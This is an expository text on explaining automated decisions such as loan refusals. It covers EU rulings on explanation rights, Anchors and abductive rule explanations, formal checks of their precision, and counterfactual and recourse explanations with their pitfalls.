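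Such checks only make the prose match the SHAP values, and readers may still misunderstand those values. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accurate, well-written prose helps language models acting as judges with five tasks based on forecasts of a household's electricity use. When estimating how large a forecast's error was, the judges were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and performance figures, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the prose, a difference that could easily be chance. The prose did not improve accuracy on any task, and it made the judges worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal inputs. Explanatory text raised their confidence whether or not its content was informative. The study doesn't show how people respond, but it is a reason to test such letters on them.

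### Reasons for a refusal

For lenders, the length of an explanation is also a legal matter. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that the credit agency had not given her enough information when it told her only that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally.

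A credit agency can owe an explanation even when another firm makes the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that the same EU court ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

The customer asked a second Austrian court, the Administrative Court of Vienna, to enforce the first court's decision, which meant deciding what the agency should disclose. The Vienna court's expert wanted a very thorough disclosure, which would also be long. The customer would get her personal data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. She would also get a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

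The Court of Justice of the European Union put more weight on whether the customer could understand the answer. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. An algorithm alone is not a concise or intelligible enough explanation. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

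By the same reasoning, a printout of 300 SHAP values would probably fail, because it is neither concise nor easy to understand. A top-two list could fail by being too short. In the 30-feature example, it would leave out most of the data that raised the applicant's risk.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. Van den Bulck and colleagues quote the article as requiring the explanation to cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". That wording allows a lender to be selective, but a language model that presents a favourable fact as a reason for refusal gets the main elements wrong.

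The EU court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. A contribution list of any length doesn't show this, so the bank would have to say it separately. In the 30-feature example, if the model is a weighted sum, an average value for the feature with the largest contribution would have lowered the risk from 0.63 to 0.43, and the applicant would have got the loan. The bank could truthfully say that this one fact made the difference between a loan and a refusal, although the 28 small features together added more to the score.

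## Rules that name a sufficient subset of features

A rule names only facts that were enough for the decision. It has no total to add up to, whereas shortening a contribution list always leaves something out of the total. Software estimates from samples whether the facts in *anchors* were enough, while for *abductive explanations* it proves that they were.

### What counts as an anchor

Ribeiro and colleagues designed anchors to fix a weakness in LIME. Suppose a model classes the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader could easily, and wrongly, conclude that "not" also helps a review that says "not good". The anchor for this prediction is the rule that a review containing both "not" and "bad" is positive. It applies only to reviews with both words, so a reader has no reason to use it on others.

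Two quantities describe a rule R for an input x. Its *precision* is the probability that the model gives a perturbation z the same prediction as x, if z meets the rule:

prec(R) = P[ f(z) = f(x) | z meets R ].

Its *coverage* is the probability that a random perturbation meets the rule at all. R is an anchor if x itself meets it and

P[ prec(R) ≥ τ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The analyst chooses the required precision τ and the accepted risk δ that a lucky run of samples makes a less precise rule look good enough. In the 2018 experiments, τ was 0.95 and δ was 0.05. If several rules qualify, the best is the one with the greatest coverage.

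For the refused applicant, with all eight cases equally common, the possible rules are:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 1/4 | 1 |
| missed payment | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| high debt | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| short job | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| missed payment and high debt | 1 | 1/4 |
| missed payment and short job | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| high debt and short job | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1/8 |

Only two rules reach 0.95, and "missed payment and high debt" has twice the coverage of the other, so the short job drops out.

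The definition works badly when one outcome is very common. If the bank granted 96% of all loans, the rule with no conditions would have a precision of 0.96 for every successful applicant. It would qualify as an anchor with the greatest possible coverage but explain nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this in their main examples by training the models on balanced data.

### How the search works

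Twenty yes/no features allow about a million rules for a single applicant, so the program builds rules one condition at a time instead of testing them all. It starts with no conditions, tries adding each of the applicant's features in turn, keeps the most precise rules and repeats.

Estimating a rule's precision requires running the model repeatedly, and most candidate rules aren't promising enough to justify many runs. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice among candidates as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule corresponds to one machine. A play consists of drawing a perturbation that meets the rule and running the model on it, and it counts as a win if the prediction stays the same.

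An algorithm called KL-LUCB chooses which rules to sample. It keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. At every step it samples the rule with the best average so far and the rival whose interval has the highest upper limit, since that rival could most plausibly be better. It stops when the rival's upper limit is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower limit. In the loan model, "missed payment" and "high debt" tie at exactly 1/2, so no amount of sampling could separate them, but the tolerance, 0.1 by default, lets the search move on.

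The program then keeps sampling perturbations under the chosen rule until it can determine, with the required confidence, whether the precision is above or below τ. Even for a perfect rule, it takes 59 perturbations, all leaving the prediction unchanged, to establish with 95% confidence that the precision exceeds 0.95. For a rule with a true precision of 0.96, it takes roughly a thousand perturbations.

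*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) described an earlier version that kept a single rule at each step and looked for the shortest one that was precise enough, so it could never undo a bad early choice. The 2018 version uses *beam search*, which keeps the ten best rules at each step. It also discards any rule whose coverage is already below that of the best anchor found, because adding conditions can only reduce coverage.

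Beam search can still miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a model with 30 independent yes/no features refuses everyone whose first two answers match, and half of people answer yes to each question. Every rule with one condition then has a precision of 1/2, so the ten that the search keeps after the first step are random. There is a 44% chance that neither important feature is among them. The search may find them later, but the rule will then include conditions that don't affect the prediction.

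### How well anchors predict other cases

To test the rules, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who each saw one explanation and applied it to new cases. They trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a neural network on each of three data sets, which covered income, reoffending and Lending Club loans. The anchor user predicted only when the rule applied. The first LIME user applied the weights to every case, however different from the original.

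A second LIME user made a prediction only when LIME's surrogate gave a probability above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold to match the anchor user's precision, so that the two users' coverage could be compared fairly. The table gives the range over the three models.

| Data set | Anchor precision | LIME precision, applied to every case | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage at the same precision as anchors |
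|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6–96.2% | 79.6–81.0% | 7.6–10.7% | 17.3–21.6% |
| Reoffending | 93.4–95.8% | 65.7–76.6% | 1.1–6.8% | 1.5–17.3% |
| Lending Club | 96.7–99.7% | 77.0–80.2% | 16.6–28.6% | 5.4–12.2% |

The anchors came close to their target precision on new cases. LIME covered more cases than the anchors for five of the nine models and fewer for the other four. But no real user could match the second LIME user, because the researchers tuned that user's threshold on the test cases, and the right value varied from 67% to 91%.

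LIME explanations are meant to be local, so the first LIME user is a harsh test of them, but it shows what happens to a reader who overlooks this. In a small study by the same researchers, anchors also let real people predict a model's output more accurately.

The low coverage is a limitation. A typical anchor for the boosted trees that predicted reoffending applied to fewer than one case in 20, so someone who wants to understand the whole model needs several rules. Ribeiro and colleagues found that ten well-chosen rules could cover about half the cases.

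### When anchors are long or misleading

Near the model's cut-off, almost any change can reverse the prediction, so the rule has to fix almost every feature. One man in the income data had a predicted probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000. The data had 12 features, and his anchor had nine conditions, including his age group, race, education, occupation and country. It shows little more than that the prediction was near the cut-off. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more useful in such cases. Demanding more precision makes the problem worse, and *ReasonX* (2026) found that it lengthened the rules and reduced their coverage.

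Precision also depends on how the program draws its perturbations. For tables, it uses marginal replacement, taking every feature outside the rule from another row. Suppose that missed payments and high debt always occurred together, in half of all applicants. To test the rule "missed payment", the program would combine the missed payment with other applicants' debts, half of which would be low. The precision would therefore be 1/2, and the anchor would need both conditions. If the program sampled only real applicants with a missed payment, the bank would refuse all of them, and "missed payment" alone would be an anchor.

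For images, the program keeps some patches and pastes a different photograph over the rest. Google's Inception network could still recognize a beagle when the result made it seem to have a human body or to be underwater. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that such pictures are unrealistic.

Numerical features cause another difficulty, because the standard method puts them into bins. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a study of how people read explanations, notes that Anchors was one of only two displays it tested that showed binned values. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000, and one bin runs from £22,000 to £31,000 with incomes spread evenly across it. For a refused applicant in that bin, the income condition has a precision of 8/9, or 0.89. The bank looks only at income, so adding other conditions can't raise the precision, and no anchor exists for this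 applicant even though income alone explains the refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues say that the search always succeeds because a rule that matches the input exactly is always an anchor, but a rule made of bins never matches exactly.

A precision of 0.95 also doesn't show where the exceptions are, and they could be the people most like the applicant. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an anchor with precision of exactly 1 is informative about any model, however flexible, but that an anchor with lower precision may not be.

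### Rules that contradict each other

Two anchors can apply to the same person and predict opposite results. "Applicants with a missed payment are refused" and "applicants with low debt get the loan" conflict for anyone with a missed payment and low debt. Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts unlikely because each rule is so precise.

In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) repeated the 2018 experiments on the same three data sets, adding random forests as a fourth type of model. They generated anchors for all the validation cases, used a logic solver to look for conflicts, and found some in all 12 combinations of data set and model. Among pairs of rules with opposite predictions, the share in conflict ranged from 0.25%, for a random forest on reoffending, to 9.38%, for a logistic regression on Lending Club loans.

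These figures count a conflict if any possible input meets both rules, even if no such person exists. The solver excluded people who were both over 50 and under 30, but not husbands who were unmarried. The number of real people who would receive contradictory explanations could be much smaller.

Logistic regression had the highest share on every data set. Siala and colleagues suggest that anchors are worse when the model predicts less accurately. Another possible reason is that logistic regression's anchors are broader, and broad rules overlap more easily. In the 2018 test, its anchors had the greatest coverage on all three data sets.

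Two high-precision rules can still predict opposite outcomes for the same person. When there are only two outcomes, everyone who meets both rules is an exception to one of them, so if both rules are 95% precise for the same population, the overlap can be at most 5% of the sum of their coverages. But a rule that covers 1% of people can lie entirely inside one that covers 30% and predicts the opposite. A lender that gives anchors to customers should check new rules against old ones, which took Siala and colleagues at most 11 seconds per model.

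### Making the search faster

In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) timed the original method on several models. An explanation took less than a second for boosted trees on the income data, about a minute for an image classifier, and more than eight minutes for Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on a short film review. Running Llama 3 on perturbations took nearly all of that time.

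The method saves partial rules from earlier searches once they reach a precision of 0.8. When a similar input arrives, it retrieves a saved rule and replaces the rule's conditions with the closest features of the new input. For example, a rule based on the word "best" in one review might become a rule based on "nice" in another. The ordinary search then adds conditions until the precision reaches 0.95.

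This cut the average time for Llama 3 from 513 seconds to 59, with 87% fewer samples. For the other models in the main test, explanations were 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast. The rules were somewhat longer, averaging 5.4 conditions for Llama 3 instead of 4.3, and had slightly lower coverage. Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6 for both methods, so they required only 40% confidence that a rule was precise enough, compared with 95% in the 2018 paper. Both methods would take longer with a stricter setting.

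### Rules with a guarantee

An abductive explanation removes the uncertainty about precision. In the notation of Létoffé and colleagues, a set of features X is sufficient for the prediction p = π(v) if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then π(x) = p.

A subset of features is sufficient if every input that shares its values gets the same prediction. It is an abductive explanation if it also has no unnecessary features. For numeric features, the inputs covered by this guarantee need limits. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) lets each feature outside the subset take any value between a fixed minimum and maximum, so the guarantee holds only within those ranges.

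A simple procedure finds one of these sets. It starts with all the applicant's values fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, it checks whether any input with the remaining fixed values gets a different prediction. If so, it fixes the released value again. For the refused applicant, releasing the missed payment allows the case A = 0, B = 1, C = 1, which gets a loan, so the missed payment must stay. Releasing the high debt also allows a loan, so it must stay too. Releasing the short job doesn't, so the procedure drops it, leaving the same two facts as in the anchor. A model with 21 features needs 21 such checks.

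Each check is a search for a counterexample, and a logic solver can do it without trying every input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, worked out how to do this for boosted trees. They write every path through every tree as a constraint of the form "if these conditions hold, this tree adds this number". Further constraints add up the numbers, fix the features in the set and require some other class to win. The solver either finds an input that satisfies all the constraints, which is a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

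The order in which the procedure releases features can change the answer. Suppose an applicant with no missed payment, low debt and longer employment gets the loan. The procedure ends with "low debt" if it tries to release the missed-payment field first and with "no missed payment" if it starts with debt, and both answers are correct. It also isn't guaranteed to find the shortest set, which is harder to find. On German credit data, Ignatiev and colleagues' program took about 8 seconds on average to turn a faulty anchor into a guaranteed set, and 63 seconds to find a shortest one.

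### Which models allow it

Létoffé and colleagues report that several families of models have algorithms whose running time grows only as a power of the model's size. For a single decision tree, a program can check a set of features by testing whether their fixed values rule out the path to every leaf with a different prediction. For a weighted sum, it can give every free feature its most adverse value and see whether the decision changes. The same method works for any model in which increasing a given feature always moves the score in the same direction.

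Readable models are not always easy to explain in this way. The loan tree splits on missed payments, then debt, then time in the job, so the path for the applicant with none of the three problems has three conditions, although one is enough to guarantee the prediction. Siala and colleagues point out that finding an abductive explanation for a decision list, a chain of "if … else if" rules, is computationally hard in general. They prove that in an unordered set of rules, the rule that fires is an abductive explanation if no rules conflict and no condition is redundant. But the widely used Orange software produced rule sets in which about half of all pairs of rules with different predictions conflicted.

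Boosted trees and neural networks have no known fast algorithm that works in every case, but solvers work well on small models. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) explained models with 25 shallow trees per class in an average of 0.08 seconds, versus 0.35 seconds for Anchors. Unlike Anchors, the solver needs the model's internals, so a firm can't use it on a model it can only query.

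Sufficient subsets are hardest to find for large neural networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first explains a smaller network, built so that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. This set may be larger than necessary, so the program enlarges the network step by step and the set shrinks. *FAME* (2026) also accepts sets that may be too large, and measures how far they could be from minimal. It produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a deep image network, on a standard set of small photographs where exact methods are too slow.

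### How often anchors fail a formal check

A solver can also check an anchor by searching for an input that meets the rule but gets a different prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues give an example from a model that classifies animals. The anchor for a pit viper was "if an animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, it is a reptile". A toad in the same data also has none of these, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The guaranteed version of the rule has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

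They trained boosted trees on five data sets and checked the anchor for every distinct case.

| Data set | Features | Anchors with a counterexample | Mean conditions in the anchor | Mean size of a guaranteed set | Mean size of the shortest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 9 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Income | 12 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| COMPAS | 11 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
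| Reoffending | 15 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| German credit | 21 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

This test is much stricter than the one anchors are designed to pass. An anchor may have exceptions in up to 5% of samples, but here a single exception among all possible inputs counts as a failure. In the 2018 test, anchors for boosted trees on the reoffending data were right about 95% of the time, but nearly all of them could still have a counterexample. The result matters to a reader who takes the rule literally, because a customer can meet its conditions and still get the opposite decision.

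LIME's features failed less often than anchors on four of the five data sets, but the researchers had set LIME to list as many features as a guaranteed set contains. The anchors had fewer features, so they were less likely to be sufficient.

Guaranteeing a rule takes a few extra conditions on most of these data sets. On German credit, it takes an average of nine, which is a lot for an applicant to read.

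### Leaving out impossible inputs

Some counterexamples are people who could not exist, such as an unmarried husband. Guarding against them makes the guaranteed sets larger than they need to be. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues therefore used a program to extract rules that held without exception in the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the person is married". The solver then ignored any input that broke one of these rules.

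For boosted trees, the average shortest guaranteed set fell from 5.0 features to 2.8 on the income data and from 6.0 to 4.0 on the reoffending data. Across 62 versions of 24 data sets, the share of anchors without a counterexample rose from 14% to 73% for boosted trees, from 24% to 74% for decision lists and from 7% to 70% for small neural networks. Most of the failures in the stricter test therefore came from inputs that never occurred in the data, although more than a quarter of the anchors still failed without them.

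A combination of feature values that never occurred in the data may still be possible. Each extracted rule was about 99% accurate on new cases, but there were about 2,000 rules per data set, so many real people may break at least one. The guarantee doesn't cover these people, who are likely to have unusual circumstances. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues' program can list the extracted rules that an explanation relied on, so a person can reject any that are false.

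### Rules from a local decision tree

LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018, gets its rule from a surrogate model, just as LIME gets its weights from one. It generates inputs similar to the applicant's, some with the same prediction and some with a different one, and trains a small decision tree on them. The path the applicant follows through the tree becomes the rule. Nearby paths that end in the other decision show what would have changed the result. A tree trained on the eight loan cases would give the rule "missed payment and high debt" and two alternatives, one without the missed payment and one with low debt.

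The rule is certain to hold for the tree but not for the bank's model, so its value depends on how closely the tree matches the model. *ReasonX* also takes its rules from a surrogate tree. It was ten to a hundred times as fast as Anchors because it doesn't need to run new perturbations through the model for every rule. But its rules were longer on average, and it sometimes returned none because the tree's confidence in its prediction for the case was too low.

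### What a rule hides

A rule doesn't show how much each condition mattered. The rule "missed payment and high debt" would be the same if one condition had added 0.49 to the score and the other 0.01, as long as the refusal needed both.

The rule also does not show how close the decision was. An applicant with a risk of 0.6 and one with a risk of 0.8 get the same rule, and neither can tell from it that the short job accounts for the difference. If the bank raised its cut-off to 0.7, the first applicant would get the loan, and the rule explaining the second applicant's refusal would need all three facts.

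More than one rule may be valid for the same prediction, and a reader who sees only one can draw the wrong conclusion. For example, an applicant with no missed payments and low debt might hear only that having no missed payments was enough to get the loan. The applicant would naturally infer that a missed payment would have lost them the loan, but they would still have got it because their low debt was also enough.

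A single prediction can have many valid rules. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least five out of ten warning signs, and an applicant has all ten. Any five of the signs guarantee the refusal, so there are 252 abductive explanations of the same length. Each omits five signs that count as much as the five it names, and the lender could choose to give whichever explanation was least embarrassing. None of them shows the applicant how to get the loan, which would require clearing six of the ten signs so that none of the 252 rules applies.

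## Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

When a loan is refused, a contrastive explanation starts from the approval the applicant wanted and includes only the factors that made the difference. A rule can guarantee a refusal without showing the applicant how to get a loan.

### Why this rather than that

Many why-questions contain an unstated comparison. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, but not why it happened in India rather than in other countries that had the same drought. A lack of food reserves might explain that. Philosophers call the event the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*.

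On Lipton's account, a good answer cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the foil. For example, a scholar might visit Monash University rather than Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains the choice only if Oxford didn't send one too. The answer can leave out everything the two cases share, so it is usually short.

A contrastive explanation can also be more useful than a complete one. Suppose a car is belching black smoke. A full list of conditions that guarantee the smoke would include many that the engine needs to run at all, and removing one of those might only stop the car. A mechanic needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. An abductive explanation can have the same weakness as the full list.

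Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 social science publications and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive. He also found that people pick one or two causes out of many, find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and fit an explanation to what they think the listener believes. Philosophers still dispute whether all scientific explanations are contrastive (Shan, *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*), but a bank only needs to know that a refused applicant usually has an alternative in mind.

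### Does the theory fit a model?

Miller's evidence concerns people explaining events to each other, and a model's output is a different kind of event. In one way, though, the theory fits models better, because we can change a model's input and compare the two outputs. Lipton points out that the ideal way to find out why Smith fell ill would be to compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed well. Since nobody can do that, we compare him with a similar person who stayed well.

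With a model, a program can make the ideal comparison by changing one of the applicant's features, leaving everything else alone and running the model again. Clearing either the missed payment or the high debt gets the applicant the loan, but a longer time in the job doesn't. The answer to "why a refusal rather than a loan?" therefore includes the missed payment and the debt but not the short time in the job.

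The foil is not always so obvious. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that choosing one is difficult when a model has several classes. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a borrower who wants a loan only at a low interest rate. Being told how to qualify for an expensive loan doesn't help this borrower, who may not realize that a cheaper one was available. When the output is a score, the foil has to be another score. SHAP always uses the base value, so its list explains why the score is 0.80 rather than 0.325, which few applicants would ask.

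Even a clear foil may leave more than one answer. If the applicant had got the loan, the reason might have been a clean payment record or a low debt. Lipton proposes a more specific comparison. An applicant who asks why a neighbour with the same missed payment and time in the job got a loan can get a single answer, the debt. But the bank rarely knows which comparison an applicant has in mind.

### Searching for the nearest different result

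Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, answered the contrastive question by searching for the smallest change to the input that produces the desired output. They wanted these counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without requiring a firm to disclose how its model works.

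Training a neural network means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of [ λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here x is the original input, x′ the changed one, f the model, y′ the output we want and d a measure of distance. The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes distance from x. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. It repeats the search from several random starting points because a single run can get stuck on a poor answer.

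The choice of distance strongly affects the result. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its median. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone.

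They demonstrated this with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. The table shows the changes the search found that would lower one white student's predicted grade from above average to average.

| Distance measure | Earlier grades | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared differences, unscaled | −1.6 | 45.9 |
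| Squared differences, scaled | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The unscaled search suggested an impossible grade average because grades cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades counted as small. Dividing by the median absolute deviation, the recommended measure, fails when more than half of all people share the same value of a feature, because the deviation is then zero. This would happen at a bank where only a fifth of applicants had missed a payment. In such cases, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, use the standard deviation instead.

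The nearest input with a different result may also be unrealistic. Nearly the same search produces *adversarial examples*, images that a network assigns to another class after changes people barely notice. Wachter and colleagues suggest that these images lie just outside the space of real ones, and conclude that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close to the original input.

### Several answers, missing features and ranges

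For the refused applicant, clearing the missed payment and clearing the debt are equally small changes. If a program returns only one, the applicant doesn't learn of the other. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several counterfactuals, which can often be found by running the search from different random starting points.

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, looks for a whole set at once. It rewards a set whose members get the desired result, stay close to the original and differ from each other. For two counterfactuals at a distance D from each other, the measure of diversity is

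1 − 1/(1 + D)².

Two identical answers score 0. Suppose distance is the number of features that differ. An answer that clears only the missed payment and one that clears only the debt are then a distance of 2 apart, and the pair scores 0.89. If both answers clear the missed payment and one also requires a longer time in the job, the pair scores 0.75, and the longer time in the job is an unnecessary change.

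In 2018, Dhurandhar and colleagues drew attention to what is absent from an input. A *pertinent negative* is a minimal addition that would change the result. For a handwritten 4 with an open top, this could be the stroke that would make it a 9. For a successful loan applicant with a missed payment, low debt and a short time in their job, it is high debt. The refused applicant already has high debt as well as the other two problems, so there is nothing to add. The idea works well where "absent" has a clear meaning, as with ink on paper, but less well for a feature such as income.

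Other methods return a range for each feature instead of a single value. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) credits this idea to Maragno and colleagues. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of pounds to twice their years in the job and requires a total of at least 40. An applicant with £30,000 and three years has a total of 36. A single counterfactual would be an income of £34,000. The range would be an income of £34,000 or more with at least three years in the job, so the applicant would know that going over the target is safe. However, this range leaves out other combinations that would be enough, such as £32,000 and four years.

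### How contrasts and rules fit together

The rules in the previous section and the contrasts here are two descriptions of the same behaviour. In their formal version, Létoffé and colleagues define a *contrastive explanation* as a smallest set of features that can change the prediction when every other feature stays fixed. A set Y is large enough if

there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and π(x) ≠ p.

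The refused applicant has two such sets, {A} and {B}. The only abductive explanation is {A, B}, which shares a feature with each.

Every abductive set must share at least one feature with every contrastive set. If the two had no feature in common, we could keep the abductive set fixed and change the prediction by altering the contrastive set, so the abductive set would not guarantee the prediction. Conversely, fixing one feature from each contrastive set guarantees the prediction, because any change that alters the prediction must alter every feature in at least one contrastive set. The abductive explanations are therefore exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa.

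For an applicant with no missed payment and low debt, the roles reverse. Either fact guarantees the loan, so the applicant would lose it only if both changed. At the bank that refuses anyone with at least five of ten warning signs, an applicant with all ten has 210 contrastive explanations of six signs each, in addition to the 252 abductive explanations.

Software can use this relationship to derive one kind from the other. For a single decision tree, it can quickly list all the contrastive sets and then work out the abductive ones. However, a contrastive set only names features, not how much they must change. An applicant whose set includes income still needs a counterfactual to know whether a pay rise of £100 or £100,000 is required.

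### Changes people can't or shouldn't make

Whether a counterfactual is reasonable depends on its use. If the missed payment on the bank's record is a mistake, the applicant can have it corrected and get the loan. Wachter and colleagues give such corrections as one reason for treating features as independent, because correcting one error doesn't change the rest of the record. If the record is right, the applicant can't undo the missed payment, so useful advice would mention only the debt.

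Many programs search for counterfactuals only among features that a person can change. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) describes a system that explains the behaviour of smart homes. The system first discards changes outside the user's control, such as the weather, then ranks the rest by criteria that include how many changes are needed and how unusual each one is. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead trains the model so that its counterfactuals are plausible and possible to act on.

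Restricting the search can hide discrimination. In the law school example, the recommended method's counterfactuals showed that Black students with below-average predictions would have had average ones if their exam scores had been higher and they had been white. A search limited to exam scores would have left out race. Barocas and colleagues warn that people given such a restricted explanation may believe a result was within their control when it was not. Even an unrestricted search can't show that a model doesn't discriminate, because a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged shows only one way to change the result. A bank should therefore use the restricted search for advice and test the effect of protected characteristics separately.

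Changing one feature may also change another. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that considers income and time in the current job. An applicant who is told to earn more might take a better-paid job, restart their time in the job and be refused again. If they waited for a raise instead, both would increase, so a smaller raise than the explanation stated might be enough.

The recommended change also depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose an applicant would get the loan with either $8,000 more income or one more year in the job. If a year is equivalent to $5,000 on the scale derived from the lender's data, waiting is the smaller change, so the explanation will recommend that. If another lender's data make a year equivalent to $10,000, the explanation will recommend earning more. These scales don't measure how hard each change would be for this applicant, which depends on their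 health, family and job prospects.

### Assumptions shared with lists of reasons

Barocas and colleagues show that the lists of "principal reasons" that US lenders must give refused applicants depend on many of the same assumptions. These lists usually contain no more than four reasons. The official guidance suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either the average of all applicants or the average of those who only just passed. The two options resemble SHAP with different sets of background data, and neither measures what would have changed the decision.

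A principal reason is meant to justify the refusal, so it may be something the applicant can't change, whereas a counterfactual is meant to help the applicant succeed, so it may omit the factor that counted most against them. Both name a few features and leave out the rest, which can mislead the applicant. For example, someone who is told to earn more and borrow less, but not that time in the job counts, may change jobs for higher pay and be refused again.

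Both also assume that moving in the right direction always helps. A model may favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target could be refused. A reason given only as "length of employment" doesn't even show which direction is better. Giving the target as a range with an upper limit would solve this problem.

To tailor an explanation, a lender would need to know much more about the applicant's life, which would reduce the applicant's privacy. It could instead offer many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, and let the applicant choose. But the more the lender shows, the easier it becomes to reconstruct its model. If the lender chooses, it may do so in its own interest, for example by explaining how to qualify for the interest rate that is most profitable for the lender.

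### Changing the prediction without changing the prospects

A counterfactual can change the model's output without changing what the output estimates, such as whether the applicant will repay. Paying off a debt probably makes the applicant more likely to repay the new loan, whereas moving the debt to a relative who doesn't report it changes little besides the bank's record.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that advice on how to change a model's decision can stop working because people follow it. In its example, a model selects software engineers for interviews. It favours applicants with a master's degree, which makes people better engineers, and those with a lot of activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, which results from being a good engineer. If the firm advises rejected applicants to be more active, many will use programs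 that generate activity automatically. When the firm refits the model on the new data, activity no longer predicts skill, and the model rejects the people who followed the advice.

One study compared three methods. Ordinary counterfactuals look for the easiest change to the input that gets a good prediction. *Causal recourse* looks for the easiest action that does so, taking into account its effects on other features. *Improvement-focused recourse* looks for the easiest action that makes the person likely to be qualified. In a test based on real data about college grades, refitting the model cut the acceptance rate by nearly 80% for people who had followed either of the first two methods. The acceptance rate for improvement-focused recourse didn't change in any of the tests.

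König and colleagues set up their test so that changing a symptom, such as GitHub activity, counted as less effort than changing a cause. The test therefore shows how badly advice can fail when it targets symptoms, but not how often ordinary counterfactuals target them.

Even good advice can fail if the model uses symptoms to decide whom to reject. In another of their examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified. The applicants the model rejects have no degree and tend to lack independence, so only 18% of them are qualified after getting a degree. Once enough of them reapply, the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree. Improvement-focused advice is still the best of the three for an applicant, who at least gains a real qualification, but it requires knowing what causes what.

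### When the bank retrains its model

A model can also change for reasons unrelated to the advice. Suppose again that missed payments and high debt always occurred together in the training data, and the bank's model uses only debt. The bank advises the applicant to pay off the debt. By the time the applicant has done so, the bank has retrained its model to use only missed payments. The risk is still 0.80, so the bank refuses again.

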